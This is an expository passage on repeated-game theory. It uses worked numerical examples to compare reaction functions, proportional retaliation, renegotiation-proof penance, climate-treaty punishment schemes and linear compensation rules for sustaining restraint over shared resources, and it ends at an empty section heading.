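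However, replies that shrink over time do not make the rule credible. Economists call a rule that sets a firm's output from its rival's last output a *reaction function*. Friedman studied equilibria in such rules in 1968, but it remained unclear whether these equilibria could be subgame-perfect. In *Subgame perfect reaction function equilibria in discounted duopoly supergames are trivial*, Stanford (1986) proved that, for a general class of two-firm games with discounting, they are subgame-perfect only if both firms produce the one-round equilibrium amounts in every round, whatever happened before.

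The running example, which is also a duopoly, shows why. Suppose Ann and Ben both follow reaction functions. Ben's use this round depends on what Ann took last round, so she knows what he is about to take. But her reaction function ignores what she took last round, so it prescribes the same use whatever he is about to take.

Suppose Ben might be about to take 30 or 35, and under her rule Ann takes 30 after some of his moves and 32 after others. For the rule to be credible, 30 and 32 must both be best choices for her whether he takes 30 or 35. Ben's later use will depend on what she does now, so the future consequences of each choice are the same in both cases. But the 2 extra units are worth 10 less to her when he takes 35, so she can't be indifferent between 30 and 32 in both cases.

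So if Ben's rule ever varies his use, Ann's rule must have her always take the same amount. But then nothing Ben does affects her later use, and he has no reason to vary his. Both must therefore take a constant amount, and 40 each is the only pair of amounts at which neither has a reason to change their own.

The result depends on discounting. *On continuous reaction function equilibria in duopoly supergames with mean payoffs* (1986), a companion study, shows that straight-line reaction functions do sustain collusion in subgame-perfect equilibrium when firms care only about their average profit over an endless game. In the running example, each user could take 32 units plus three-quarters of the amount by which its partner exceeded 32 in the previous round. After any breach, the excess shrinks and both return to 32, so following the rule always gives an average of 1,792. No other plan gives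 more against a partner who follows it. Rounds in which a user's response isn't quite its best choice affect a discounted payoff, even when δ is very close to 1, but not the average.

### An exception for separable payoffs

The argument against reaction functions depends on Ann's extra units being worth less when Ben takes more. Kamihigashi and Furusawa study games without this interaction. Each player's payoff is *additively separable*, meaning it is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the other player's. A player's current choice affects only their own immediate cost or gain and the other player's response in the next round, so the other player's current action doesn't matter to that choice.

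The helping game is separable, and it allows proportional responses if players can give part of the usual help. Suppose a player can give any share s of full help, at a cost of s to itself and a benefit of 3s to its partner. Giving one unit less saves 1 now. If the partner responds by giving m units less in the next round, that loses 3δm in present value. The two are equal when

m = cost/(δ × benefit) = 1/(3δ)

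At δ = 0.9, this is 0.37. Each player can give 0.63 plus 0.37 times what the other gave in the previous round. If Ann once gives nothing, Ben gives 0.37 less than full help in the next round, Ann gives 0.14 less in the round after that, and Ben then gives 0.05 less. If both start out giving nothing, each gives 0.63 in the next round, then 0.86, then 0.95. Kamihigashi and Furusawa describe the same gradual rise to full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where the players choose how likely they are to cooperate.

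If δ is below 1/3, the required rate is more than 1, and the only equilibrium in such rules is for nobody to help. If δ is exactly 1/3, the rate is 1, and tit-for-tat is credible only at this value. If δ is above 1/3, there are many equilibria. For example, if the players leave out the constant 0.63 and give 0.37 times what they last received, help dies out.

The rule is credible only because it makes each player indifferent. If Ben follows it, Ann earns the same whatever she gives, so she has no reason either to depart from the rule or to follow it. Generous tit-for-tat, a closely related rule, has the same weakness, and at δ = 0.9 it forgives a refusal with the same probability of 0.63.

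It also requires each player to know the other's patience exactly. Suppose Ben responds at a rate of 0.37, but Ann's δ is really 0.8. She gains 1 by withholding a unit of help and loses 0.89, so she never helps. If her δ is 0.95, she loses 1.06, so she always helps, even when she should be retaliating. Ben could allow for error by responding more strongly. That would deter Ann from withholding help, but she would also no longer want to retaliate when he withholds it. Kalai and colleagues objected to tit-for-tat on the same grounds.

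Separable payoffs also arise outside the helping game. Kamihigashi and Furusawa (2007), in *Global Dynamics in Infinitely Repeated Games with Additively Separable Continuous Payoffs*, mention pollution and contributions to a public good, provided each player's payoff is linear in the total. Suppose cutting emissions by g units costs a country g², and each unit it cuts is worth 40 to its neighbour. Their joint payoff is highest when each cuts 20 units. If δ = 0.9, they can sustain this when each responds to the other's last cut of g units with a cut of (320 + g²)/36, up to a maximum of 20. Near 20, however, each unit by which one country falls short reduces the other's next cut by about 1.11 units. If one country falls slightly short, the shortfall therefore grows with each reply until both cut only 16 units.

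The two countries can avoid this by aiming for cuts of 18 units and responding to a cut of g with a cut of 9 + g²/36, capped at 18. Each country then answers a shortfall with a smaller one, and the cuts gradually return to 18. Each gives up 4 of the 400 it would earn at the optimum.

Kamihigashi and Furusawa find the same contrast in a model of two firms that set prices and care about the logarithm of their profit. In some equilibria, a small price cut sets off a price war that ends at the one-round price, while in others the rival answers with a smaller cut and the high price returns. In both kinds, if one firm raises its price above the agreed level, the other does not follow.

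### Allowances and a record of blame

The resource game isn't separable, so its users have to remember more than their partner's last use. They can do this by tracking an allowance for each user, which starts at, say, 30 units. If one user exceeds its allowance by e units, the other's allowance for the next round is 30 + e/δ, up to a limit of 45, while the offender's is 30. If both exceed their allowances, only the difference between the two excesses counts. A user commits an offence only by exceeding its current allowance, so it may use the extra units without penalty.

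This plan is subgame-perfect if δ is at least 0.5. A retaliator wants to use its whole allowance, which is never more than 45, its best reply to a partner at 30. If it exceeds the allowance, it becomes the offender. The offender also does best to stay at 30 during the retaliation, since overusing again would gain it less than before and provoke the same response. The hardest offence to deter is taking 45 units, which gains the offender 225 and loses it 450δ. The 0.5 threshold is slightly lower than grim trigger's 0.53, although an offender faces only one round of retaliation and a slip of one unit does hardly any damage.

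Samuelson (1987), in *Non-trivial subgame perfect duopoly equilibria can be supported by continuous reaction functions*, showed that two firms can sustain outcomes other than the one-round equilibrium without sudden jumps in their responses. Friedman and Samuelson later developed strategies that resemble a gradual version of grim trigger and do not require players to record who was responsible for a breach. After a breach, all players move part of the way towards the one-round equilibrium, and further if the breach was larger.

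In the running example, this shared retaliation must be large relative to a small breach. If both users take d units more than 30, each earns 1,800 − 2d², so a small joint increase barely reduces their earnings. At δ = 0.9, deterring one extra unit with one round of shared retaliation requires both users to take 4 more units each. Deterring a tenth of a unit requires 1.3 more units each. One-sided retaliation requires only 1.11 and 0.11 units, respectively, because the offender bears the loss alone.

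Friedman and Samuelson (1991), in *An Extension of the "Folk Theorem" with Continuous Reaction Functions*, added a record of who was to blame. They used it to prove a continuous version of Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem. The players update two kinds of number after every round:

- **The level of cooperation** starts at 1. A breach lowers it by the offender's gain, measured as a share of the most it could have gained. In rounds without a breach, a fixed fraction of the gap between the current level and 1 closes.
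- **The shares of blame** start out equal and always add up to 1. A breach raises the offender's share and reduces all the others in the same proportion. They stay the same when nobody breaks the agreement.

Suppose two users have agreed to take about 30 units each, and that each round cooperation recovers a fifth of what it has lost. A user who takes one extra unit gains 29, or 13% of the maximum possible gain of 225. Cooperation falls from 1 to 0.87, then recovers to 0.90 and 0.92 over the next two rounds. The offender's share of the blame rises from 50% to 56%. If it had taken 45 units, cooperation would have fallen to 0 and the offender would have had all the blame.

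The players use these numbers as probabilities in a lottery whose result they all see. The level of cooperation is the probability that they carry out the agreement, adjusted slightly in favour of players with less blame. Otherwise they hold one player to its minmax payoff for the round, and each player's chance of being the target equals its share of the blame. After the one-unit slip, the offender has a 7% chance of being the target in the next round, and its innocent partner has a 6% chance. Neither user earns anything if either is targeted, so the slip lowers each user's expected payoff by about 230 in that round alone. The response shrinks to zero as the overuse does, but it is still much larger than the damage the overuse causes.

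The record of blame prevents players from profiting by prolonging someone else's punishment. Suppose the second player does better when the first is held to its minmax payoff than under the agreement. If breaches lowered only the level of cooperation, the second player could breach the agreement to prolong the first player's punishment. With the record, a breach also raises the second player's share of the blame, and this increase has to outweigh the gain from prolonging the punishment.

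Friedman and Samuelson prove that the strategies work for almost any feasible payoffs above the minmax if players are patient and cooperation recovers slowly enough. The payoffs must leave room for the small adjustments, so they can come arbitrarily close to the best possible but may not reach it. Players also need the common lottery in most games, and Friedman and Samuelson could remove it only under strong conditions. One set of conditions that guarantees a smooth path between outcomes excludes even the running example, a Cournot duopoly with straight-line demand and constant costs, so they treated duopolies separately.

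They also concede that players are less likely to arrive at such complicated strategies without discussing them first. The plan with allowances is easier to follow, but it was designed for one agreement between two users. Both require users to agree on what happened and how much retaliation it justifies.

### Proportional tit-for-tat

In a group, a player can't simply copy the other player's last move, because some members may have contributed while others did not. Researchers had mostly used threshold rules, under which a player contributes if at least a certain number of others did so in the last round. In *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) argue instead for *proportional tit-for-tat*, under which a player contributes with a probability equal to the share of the others who contributed in the last round. If only one member of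 a group of ten refuses, each of the other nine still contributes with probability 8/9 in the next round.

A player who follows this rule earns as much in the long run as the others do on average, however they behave. Threshold rules don't guarantee this. In a contribution game, the earnings match because the player ends up contributing as often as the others do on average, and everyone gets an equal share of the pot. Hilbe and colleagues prove the same result for the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group.

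Earning the average does not mean that the rule deters free riding. Consider again the game in which the group multiplies each contribution by λ and shares it among all n players. A player who refuses once causes, on average, one missing contribution among the other players in the next round, and each missing contribution costs it only λ/n. Those refusals lead to further ones, so the loss builds up slowly. Adding up all the later effects gives the patience that the rule requires:

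δ ≥ (n − 1)(n − λ)/((n − 1)² + λ − 1)

With λ = 2, this is 0.60 for four players and 0.88 for ten, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 under grim trigger. Proportional retaliation is therefore a much weaker threat than grim trigger in a large group.

It doesn't fully protect the group against mistakes either. If everyone follows the rule after a single mistaken refusal, the expected number of refusals stays at one in every later round. With three or more players, the group must eventually reach a state in which either everyone contributes or nobody does. For the expected number to stay at one, the probability that nobody contributes must be 1/n, where n is the number of players. In a group of ten, one mistake has a 10% chance of ending all contributions for good.

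The rule is also not credible, for the same reason as tit-for-tat. If δ is above the threshold, a player always wants to contribute, even when the rule calls for retaliation.

More forgiving versions recover better from mistakes but are easier to exploit in large groups. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) studied generous variants that accept a larger share of any loss from incomplete cooperation. With one variant, for every 100 the generous player loses, the other players' average payoff falls by only 80. A lone defector does better than a group of these players once the group has more than six members. In simulations where players copied successful strategies, generous players were the most common in groups of fewer than six. In groups of eight, the populations ended up with defectors or *extortioners*, who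 only partly match others' contributions so as to earn more than they do. The researchers concluded that repetition alone isn't enough to maintain cooperation in large groups.

One remedy is for several members to respond together. Hilbe and colleagues (2014) calculated when players can fix the average payoff of everyone else, whatever the others do. With λ = 2 and no discounting, one player can do this only in groups of four or fewer. In a group of ten, it takes four members who follow a common strategy. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) extends the theory to groups that discount the future, where a player's control depends on the first round and on group size.

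### Who decides how much is proportionate

All these rules set the size of the response in advance. A victim might instead choose its own response, which the group could correct afterwards if it was excessive. Fon and Parisi compare the two approaches in *Revenge and Retaliation*. Under what they call proportional retribution, the victim retaliates as it sees fit, and the original aggressor may then get even for any excess. Under fixed retaliation, which they associate with the biblical rule of an eye for an eye, the victim may never do more harm than it suffered. "Fixed" refers to this one-for-one limit, since the response can rise with the offence under both rules.

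The model is a short sequence of moves rather than a repeated game. Two parties each choose a level of aggression between 0 and 1. Each benefits in proportion to the harm it does, partly because victims enjoy revenge, and suffers in proportion to the square of the harm it receives. This taste for revenge makes retaliation credible without the threat of later rounds.

Suppose one party gains 8 times its own level of aggression, the other gains 6 times its own, and each loses 10 times the square of the other's level. Without any limit on retaliation, both choose the maximum and end up with −2 and −4. The two rules lead to these results:

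| Rule and first mover | Aggression by each | More aggressive party gets | Less aggressive party gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, more aggressive party first | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Proportional retribution, less aggressive party first | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed retaliation, less aggressive party first | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Under proportional retribution, the more aggressive party gets its preferred level of conflict regardless of who starts. If the other party begins with only 0.3, the aggressive one retaliates with 0.4 and accepts the remaining 0.1 in return. Under fixed retaliation, the first mover sets the level, because its opponent can only match what it did. Fon and Parisi show that the total is the same under both rules, and that it equals the social optimum only if the parties are identical. In this example the optimum is 2.5, with levels of 0.4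 and 0.3. Since fixed retaliation was no more efficient overall, they suggest that societies may have moved to it from proportional retribution because it treated weaker parties better.

The two rules also need different supervision. Fixed retaliation requires someone to stop the victim from going too far while retaliating, and Fon and Parisi describe how witnesses and an official executioner came to oversee it. Proportional retribution only requires a way to judge the response afterwards and allow a correction. A group of resource users without a warden may find proportional retribution easier to arrange, but it would tend to favour the members most willing to retaliate.

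## Repaying the overuse, and punishments nobody wants to cancel

Suppose two users have agreed to take 30 units each under grim trigger, and one takes 45. Under the plan, both now take 40 forever and earn 1,600 each a round, although going back to 30 would earn them 1,800 each. The offender can propose that they forget the breach, and its partner gains by accepting. A user who expects its partner to accept has no reason to fear the threat.

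Subgame perfection allows such threats because it requires only that neither user would gain by abandoning the punishment alone. That condition holds here, even though both users would gain by abandoning the punishment together. The same is true of Abreu's short punishment, the single round at 50 units each.

### The case against shared punishments

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this objection into a formal test. Their argument has four steps:

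1. Players who can talk before the game can also talk after a breach.
2. When they talk, they do not settle for one plan if another credible plan would give all of them more.
3. Some punishments give every player less than a return to cooperation would, so the players will cancel them when they fall due.
4. A player who expects the others to cancel a punishment can break the agreement without fear of it.

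The second step is hard to reject for a theorist who uses repeated games to explain restraint. Taking 40 units each in every round is always an equilibrium, so predicting restraint already assumes that users can agree on a better one. Farrell and Maskin point out that users with this ability can also agree to leave a bad equilibrium later.

The third step needs more care, because going back to 30 is not a credible plan either if users forgive every breach. Each would soon take 45 again. The plan they switch to must therefore pass the same test as the plan they abandon.

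Other theorists have questioned whether players can cancel a punishment so easily by talking. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by de Marzo in which the original plan has the force of a social norm, and any player can insist on returning to it at any time. In a related model by Asheim, players cannot trust an offer to cancel. One of them could pretend to accept, overuse the resource while the other holds back, and then call for a return to the norm. Under the norm, both would count as having departed from the punishment, and neither would be punished. In groups with norms this strong, threats that hurt everyone may still work.

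### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

A strategy profile prescribes how play should continue after any history. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of these continuations gives every player more than another. Grim trigger fails this test because its punishment, taking 40 for ever, gives both users less than taking 30 for ever. But an equilibrium in which both users take 40 in every round, whatever happens, passes because it has only one continuation, so an equilibrium can pass without any restraint.

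An equilibrium is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is worse for every player than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. If the punishment is that the offender takes 30 units and its partner 60 in every later round, the offender earns 900 and the partner still earns 1,800. The partner gains nothing by cancelling the punishment, so the plan passes the weak test. But if the users are patient enough, they could sustain a different division that gives the offender 1,000 and the partner 2,600. Both would prefer that division, so the plan fails the strong test.

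Farrell and Maskin prove that an agreement between two patient players can pass the weak test if, for each player, there is a pair of punishment actions that meets two conditions. The offender must earn less than under the agreement, even if it makes its best reply, and the other player must earn at least as much as under the agreement.

They apply this to a duopoly that matches the running example except for the units. When two users share the maximum payoff of 3,600, the agreement can pass the weak test if each gets more than 400, and the strong test if each gets more than 900. The 900 threshold comes from the harshest punishment that keeps the combined payoff at 3,600, in which the partner takes 60 and the offender takes nothing. An offender who refuses to comply can take 30 and earn 900, so a user who gets less than 900 from the agreement has nothing to lose by refusing. An even split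 meets both conditions, but the folk theorem's agreement in which one user gets 60 and the other 3,540 meets neither.

In other games, fewer outcomes pass these tests. When two firms compete by setting prices, each needs almost a third of the joint profit for full collusion to pass the weak test, and if the firms are patient, no equilibrium passes the strong test. Farrell and Maskin also describe a variant of stone, paper, scissors in which only the one-round equilibrium payoffs can pass. Whatever the punisher does in that game, the offender can earn at least as much as the punisher by choosing the best reply.

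### Penance

The usual remedy is *penance*, in which the offender cooperates for a time while the others do not. In the helping game, the offender helps once while its partner refuses, as contrite tit-for-tat also prescribes. The partner gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, so it doesn't want to cancel the punishment. Farrell and Maskin analyse a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and find that patient players can sustain every feasible outcome above the minmax this way. They credit van Damme with showing that players need no more patience to sustain mutual cooperation with the test than without it.

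In the resource game, the offender's penance could be to take nothing for one round while its partner takes 60, and then both return to 30. The partner earns 3,600 in that round, twice its usual payoff, so only the offender might refuse. If the offender complies, it earns nothing now and 1,800 in the next round. If it takes 30 instead, it earns 900 now but must start the penance again in the next round. It complies if δ is at least 0.5.

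| What follows a breach of the 30-unit agreement | Threshold | Would both gain by cancelling it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both take 40 for ever | 0.53 | Yes |
| Both take 50 for one round | 0.28 | Yes |
| Offender takes 30 and partner 60 for ever | 0.20 | No, the partner gets 1,800 either way |
| Offender takes 0 and partner 60 for one round | 0.50 | No, the partner gains 1,800 |

A punishment that the partner strictly prefers to carry out requires more patience from users here than Abreu's short punishment, but slightly less than grim trigger.

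If users can pay each other, they could both gain by canceling penance in the helping game but not in the resource game. In the helping game, penance lowers the pair's combined payoff from 4 to 2. The offender could pay its partner 2 to cancel the punishment, which would leave the offender with 0 instead of −1 and the partner with 4 instead of 3. In the resource game, the combined payoff is 3,600 with or without penance, so no payment could make both users better off. When a punishment keeps total use at the optimum, users therefore can't all gain by canceling it, with or without payments.

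### Treaties in which only some members punish

When more than two users share a resource, a penance scheme has to specify how many should stop cooperating. Researchers have studied this mainly for climate treaties, where cooperating means cutting emissions. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, set out the main proposals in a common model.

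Suppose ten countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country 3.5 and benefits every country, including itself, by 1. If all ten cut, each gains a net 6.5. If one country stops cutting while the others continue, it gains a further 2.5.

In a rule studied by the economist Scott Barrett, the offender must cut for one round while all the others stop cutting. The offender's cut gives each of the others only 1. In a treaty of ten, they would rather skip the punishment and keep cooperating fully, which gives each of them 6.5. They will punish only if full cooperation is worth no more than 1 to each of them, which limits the treaty to four members. Three members would be too few to deter a breach, so the treaty must have exactly four.

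Barrett later found that all countries could join if they agreed to smaller cuts, because punishers give up less when they suspend a less valuable agreement. In the example, each country can get at most 2.57 from this *consensus treaty*, when every country makes 40% of a full cut. Ten countries cutting that much achieve about as much as four countries making full cuts.

*Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) instead divides the members into two regions, each with its own agreement. After a breach, only the other members in the offender's region stop cutting emissions. They still benefit from the cuts in the other region, so they lose less by punishing. Each region can then have four members, for a total of eight.

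Froyn and Hovi went further in 2008 by choosing a fixed number of punishers from the whole membership. In the example, the right number is three. If three members stop cutting for one round while the offender and the other six continue, each punisher gets 7, more than the 6.5 it would get by cancelling the punishment. With four punishers, each would get only 6 and would prefer to cancel. With two, the offender would lose only 2 by complying, less than the 2.5 it gained from the breach. The number stays at three however many countries join, and three punishers deter a breach if δ is at least 0.83.

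| Who stops cutting after a breach | Members | Cut by each | Total cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other members | 4 | Full | 4 |
| All other members reduce their cuts (consensus treaty) | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Other members in the offender's region | 8 | Full | 8 |
| Three selected members | 10 | Full | 10 |

In general, the number of punishers can be no more than the ratio of a cut's cost to its benefit to one country, and must be more than that ratio minus 1. Exactly one whole number meets both conditions, so patient countries can always find a suitable group.

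These countries can only cut or not cut. In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, Asheim and Holtsmark (2009) allowed any level of emissions and found that a weakly renegotiation-proof treaty can still achieve the best outcome for the group if δ is high enough. Slow detection is a serious obstacle. Fujita and Takashima note that the first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, lasted five years. Its reporting rules would reveal a breach no sooner than two to three years after that, so a country that fell short at the start could go at least seven years without a response. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the factor over seven years is 0.70, which is too low for the treaty in the example.

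Selecting a few punishers also puts most of the burden on countries that did not offend. During the punishment, six innocent members keep cutting and get 3.5 instead of 6.5, just as the offender does. The three punishers gain only 0.5 each. The other seven could pay each punisher 1 to cancel the punishment, and all ten would be better off. Even without payments, smaller groups might make their own deals. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions were adequate for more than two players.

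### Linear compensation

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, proposed a rule that avoids both problems. Each member of a group has an agreed target contribution. In the first round, its *liability*, the amount it must contribute, equals the target. After that:

new liability = target + factor × (own shortfall − mean shortfall)

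A member's shortfall is the amount by which its contribution falls below its current liability. Anything contributed above the liability does not count, so no member can build up credit.

Suppose three villages maintain a sea wall, each with a target of 10 units, and the factor is 1.5. In the first round, one village contributes only 7. Its shortfall is 3, the others' are 0, and the mean shortfall is 1. That village's new liability is 10 + 1.5 × (3 − 1) = 13, and each of the others owes 10 + 1.5 × (0 − 1) = 8.5. If all three now contribute what they owe, there are no new shortfalls and every liability returns to 10.

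To see how this affects payoffs, suppose each unit costs the contributor 30, and a total of Q units is worth 40Q − Q²/2 to each of the three villages. The best total is 30 units, because at that point one more unit benefits each village by 10, and the combined benefit of 30 equals the unit's cost.

| Round | Offender contributes | Each other village contributes | Offender gets | Each other village gets |
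|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shortfall of 3 | 7 | 10 | 505.5 | 415.5 |
| 2, repayment | 13 | 8.5 | 360 | 495 |
| 3, back to the targets | 10 | 10 | 450 | 450 |

The offender gains 55.5 and then loses 90. Each of the other villages loses 34.5 and then gains 45, so at δ = 0.9 it ends up slightly better off than if nobody had fallen short.

The total stays at 30 because the differences between each shortfall and the mean add up to zero, so any increase in one liability is offset by reductions in the others. The group's combined payoff is already as high as possible, so any change that gave one village more would give another less. The three villages would therefore never all agree to cancel the repayment, which makes the rule strongly renegotiation-proof.

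Comparing the two rounds gives the required factor. A village that contributes x units too little saves 30x and loses at least 10x in benefits, so it gains at most 20x. In the next round it owes an extra two-thirds of x times the factor. At 30 per unit, this costs 20x times the factor. With the next round discounted by δ, the village gains nothing overall if the factor is at least 1/δ, or 1.11 at δ = 0.9. Heitzig and colleagues show that a factor above 1/δ is enough whenever all members benefit equally, and give a more general formula for unequal benefits.

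The same factor also deters groups. Suppose k of n members with equal benefits jointly fall short. They keep all the cost savings but bear only k/n of the lost benefits, so they gain at most a share 1 − k/n of the amount saved. The rule raises their joint liability by the factor times the same share of the shortfall. The maximum gain and the added liability therefore shrink in the same proportion as k increases. For example, if two villages each contribute 7, they gain 24 between them. In the next round each owes 11.5 and the third village owes 7, which costs the two offenders 90 together.

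Heitzig and colleagues prove that, whatever has happened before, no group of members can gain by departing from the rule if the other members still follow it. This covers joint breaches by some of the members, which worried Farrell and Maskin.

### When the offender never repays

The Kyoto Protocol treated a shortfall in emissions cuts as a debt with interest. It added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to that country's liability for the next period and left other countries' liabilities unchanged. Heitzig and colleagues make two criticisms of this rule.

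First, it makes the group contribute too much. In the sea-wall example, the offender would owe 13.9 units and each of the others 10, for a total of 33.9 instead of 30. If the three villages agreed on 12.6, 8.7 and 8.7, each would gain between 7 and 8, so they have a reason to renegotiate the debt as soon as it falls due.

Second, a village that never repays its debt goes unpunished. The other villages keep contributing 10 each, so a village can contribute 7 and earn 505.5 in every round. Its debt grows with interest, but this doesn't deter a village that has no intention of repaying.

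Under linear compensation, the other members respond to an unpaid liability by contributing less. If one village contributes 7 in every round, its shortfall grows from 3 to 6, 9 and so on, and each of the others owes 1.5 units less than in the round before. Total contributions fall from 27 units to 24, 21 and 18. The village earns 505.5, 462, 409.5 and 348 in the first four rounds, compared with 450 a round under the agreement. At δ = 0.9, its losses exceed its gains by the fourth round, and by the eighth it earns 12 a round.

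The usual one-deviation check doesn't cover endless refusal, because it requires bounded payoffs and the rule doesn't cap contributions, so Heitzig and colleagues prove this case separately. If the shortfalls have a finite discounted sum, the usual argument still works, because shortfalls far in the future add little to the total. If the sum is infinite, the loss of benefits is infinite too.

The threat works only if, after each refusal, the others expect the offender to repay in full next time, however often it has already refused. If they instead expect it to contribute 7 whatever they do, following the rule would leave them worse off. In the third round, they would get 409.5 each by cutting their contributions to 7 units as prescribed, but 417 by staying at 8.5. They might then agree between themselves to stop making cuts, which would leave the offender with 462 a round, more than it gets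 under the agreement.

### Limits, costs and targets

In the eighth round of refusal, the other villages would each owe −0.5 units, but a village cannot contribute a negative amount to a wall. In a market for emission permits, a country can make a negative contribution by selling enough permits, but the amounts still have some practical limit.

Once contributions cannot fall below zero, patience matters again. The most the rule can require of one village is all 30 units. If the village contributes 10 instead, it gains 200, and the worst that can follow is being required to contribute 30 again, which leaves it 600 worse off than contributing its target would. No factor can deter this if δ is below 1/3. Without the limit, a larger factor could always make up for a lower δ. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, for one way of sharing costs, a version with limits works if everyone gains from the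 agreed targets, the limits leave enough room and the members are patient enough.

They tested this version on a model of twelve world regions with two-year rounds and a factor of 1.22. Under one division of the targets, none of the 4,095 possible groups of regions could gain by falling short. Under another, which gave everyone on Earth the same gain, some groups of industrialised regions could gain that way. When they set each region's costs by market prices instead of in proportion to contributions, such groups could gain under both divisions. They found other limits that removed the incentive for patient regions to fall short, but called those results very preliminary.

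The rule also works only if a unit costs the same whoever contributes it. If a unit cost the offender 40 and the others 30, moving 3 units to the offender would waste 30, and the offender could pay the others to cancel the repayment. An efficient permit market solves this, because the offender can buy the extra cuts from whoever can make them most cheaply.

A factor of 1/δ is also too low in some games that Heitzig and colleagues intended to cover. They assume in their proof that contributing one unit less saves no more than the current cost of a unit. This can fail in one of the cases they include, where members share the total cost in proportion to their contributions, if the unit cost rises with the total. Suppose the unit cost equals the total number of units. A member that gives 10 of 30 units pays 300, and one that gives 9 of 29 pays 261. Giving one unit less therefore saves 39, which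 is more than the original unit cost of 30.

In the resource game, a user with a smaller allowance can gain more from each extra unit. Three users take 30 units each in a single round and 20 at the joint optimum, so the target is a cut of 10 each. If one takes 23, the rule allows it 17 in the next round and the others 21.5 each. A user with an allowance of 20 gains at most 40 per extra unit, but one with an allowance of 17 gains up to 43, so deterring it requires a repayment factor of about 1.08/δ. For a user with no allowance, the factor is 1.5/δ. Groups in this position need a safety margin, which makes the repayments larger and brings them closer to the limits on use.

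Members must also agree on the targets that the rule enforces. If the total target turns out not to be the best, the rule is only weakly renegotiation-proof, since everyone might gain from a new total. An offender could try to use the renegotiation to escape its debt, but Heitzig and colleagues show that the others can always respond with new targets that they prefer and that still count the old shortfall.

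Finally, everyone must see each contribution after every round. Accidental errors in carrying out the plan do little harm, because the response is proportional to the error and the errors don't accumulate. With three members and a factor of 1.5, random errors of about 1 unit shift the next liabilities by about 1.2 units.

### Investment, sanctions and staying out

The later paper *Prices vs. quantities for Self-enforcing Agreements* adds investment in green technology, which these models leave out. Such investment makes a country less tempted to emit but also less willing to retaliate by emitting more. A treaty that caps emissions may therefore have to discourage some countries from investing too much. In the model, a treaty that taxes emissions and subsidises investment works better, because firms can then change their investment when another government defects, which strengthens the punishment.

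*Rethinking climate agreements* (2024) compares two kinds of penalty, lower contributions and direct sanctions such as punitive tariffs. In its evolutionary model, countries decide whether and when to join a treaty and whether to penalise those that stay out. The right combination of these penalties can lead to better agreements that countries have no incentive to leave.

Repayment rules do little to restrain a country that never accepts a target. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* describes limited participation in Kyoto's first period and notes that some members may not have complied fully, despite its modest ambitions. Linear compensation could improve compliance among members, but a country outside the treaty has no liability to increase. Members would need another way to respond to outsiders, such as the tariffs that Heitzig and colleagues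 suggest might persuade them to join.

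## What users must be able to observe

Retaliation and repayment are simplest when users promptly see what each member took. In practice, they may discover overuse late, see only the group's total, or rely on readings with random errors. In laboratory experiments, Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, found that what participants could see of each other's actions affected how much they cooperated. In theory, when information is poor, users must be more patient to sustain restraint, and in some cases they suffer a loss that patience cannot remove.

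### Late detection

Suppose overuse comes to light only after L rounds. A user who breaks the 30-unit agreement can then take 45 units L times, gaining 225 each time, before both users go back to 40 for ever. Grim trigger deters this if

225(1 + δ + … + δᴸ⁻¹) ≤ 200(δᴸ + δᴸ⁺¹ + …)

which simplifies to δᴸ ≥ 9/17. When L is 1, this is the familiar threshold of 0.53.

| Rounds before detection | Threshold for the full cut | Largest cut at δ = 0.6 (units) |
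|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The last column comes from the earlier formula for the largest sustainable cut, with δᴸ in place of δ. Impatient users can sustain two-thirds of the full cut if they detect overuse after two rounds, but almost none of it if detection takes twelve.

Delay never leads users to punish an innocent partner, though. Once they know what happened, they know it for certain.

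### A total without names

Users may know exactly how much the group took in total but not how much each member took. If there are only two users, each can work out the other's use by subtracting their own from the total. With three, subtraction gives only the combined use of the other two, so a user who kept to the limit can't tell from the total which of them exceeded it.

Grim trigger and a short, harsh punishment both still work, because they punish everyone anyway. Suppose three users have agreed to take 20 units each, which earns each of them 1,200. If the total exceeds 60, all three take 40 for one round, earn nothing, and then return to 20. A user can gain 400 either by overusing while the others hold back or by taking less than 40 during the punishment. Either departure leads to punishment in the next round, which loses the user 1,200 in earnings, so the plan is subgame-perfect if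 δ is at least 1/3, compared with 0.57 for grim trigger.

In *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2007) propose a similar strategy for a resource whose stock changes over time. Users cannot observe each other's actions, and harvesting costs depend on the stock. The strategy punishes a breach harshly and then forgives it. The punishment is the worst equilibrium available, so the strategy supports cooperation under the widest possible range of conditions. Whether it succeeds depends on the discount rate, the resource's growth rate, the price of the harvest and the number of users. Tarui and colleagues add that this pattern is consistent with behaviour in experiments and case studies of common property.

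If users can't identify who overused the resource, however, the group can't demand penance or repayment from the offender. It can only use punishments that fall on everyone, and everyone would gain by cancelling those.

### Punishing when nobody cheated

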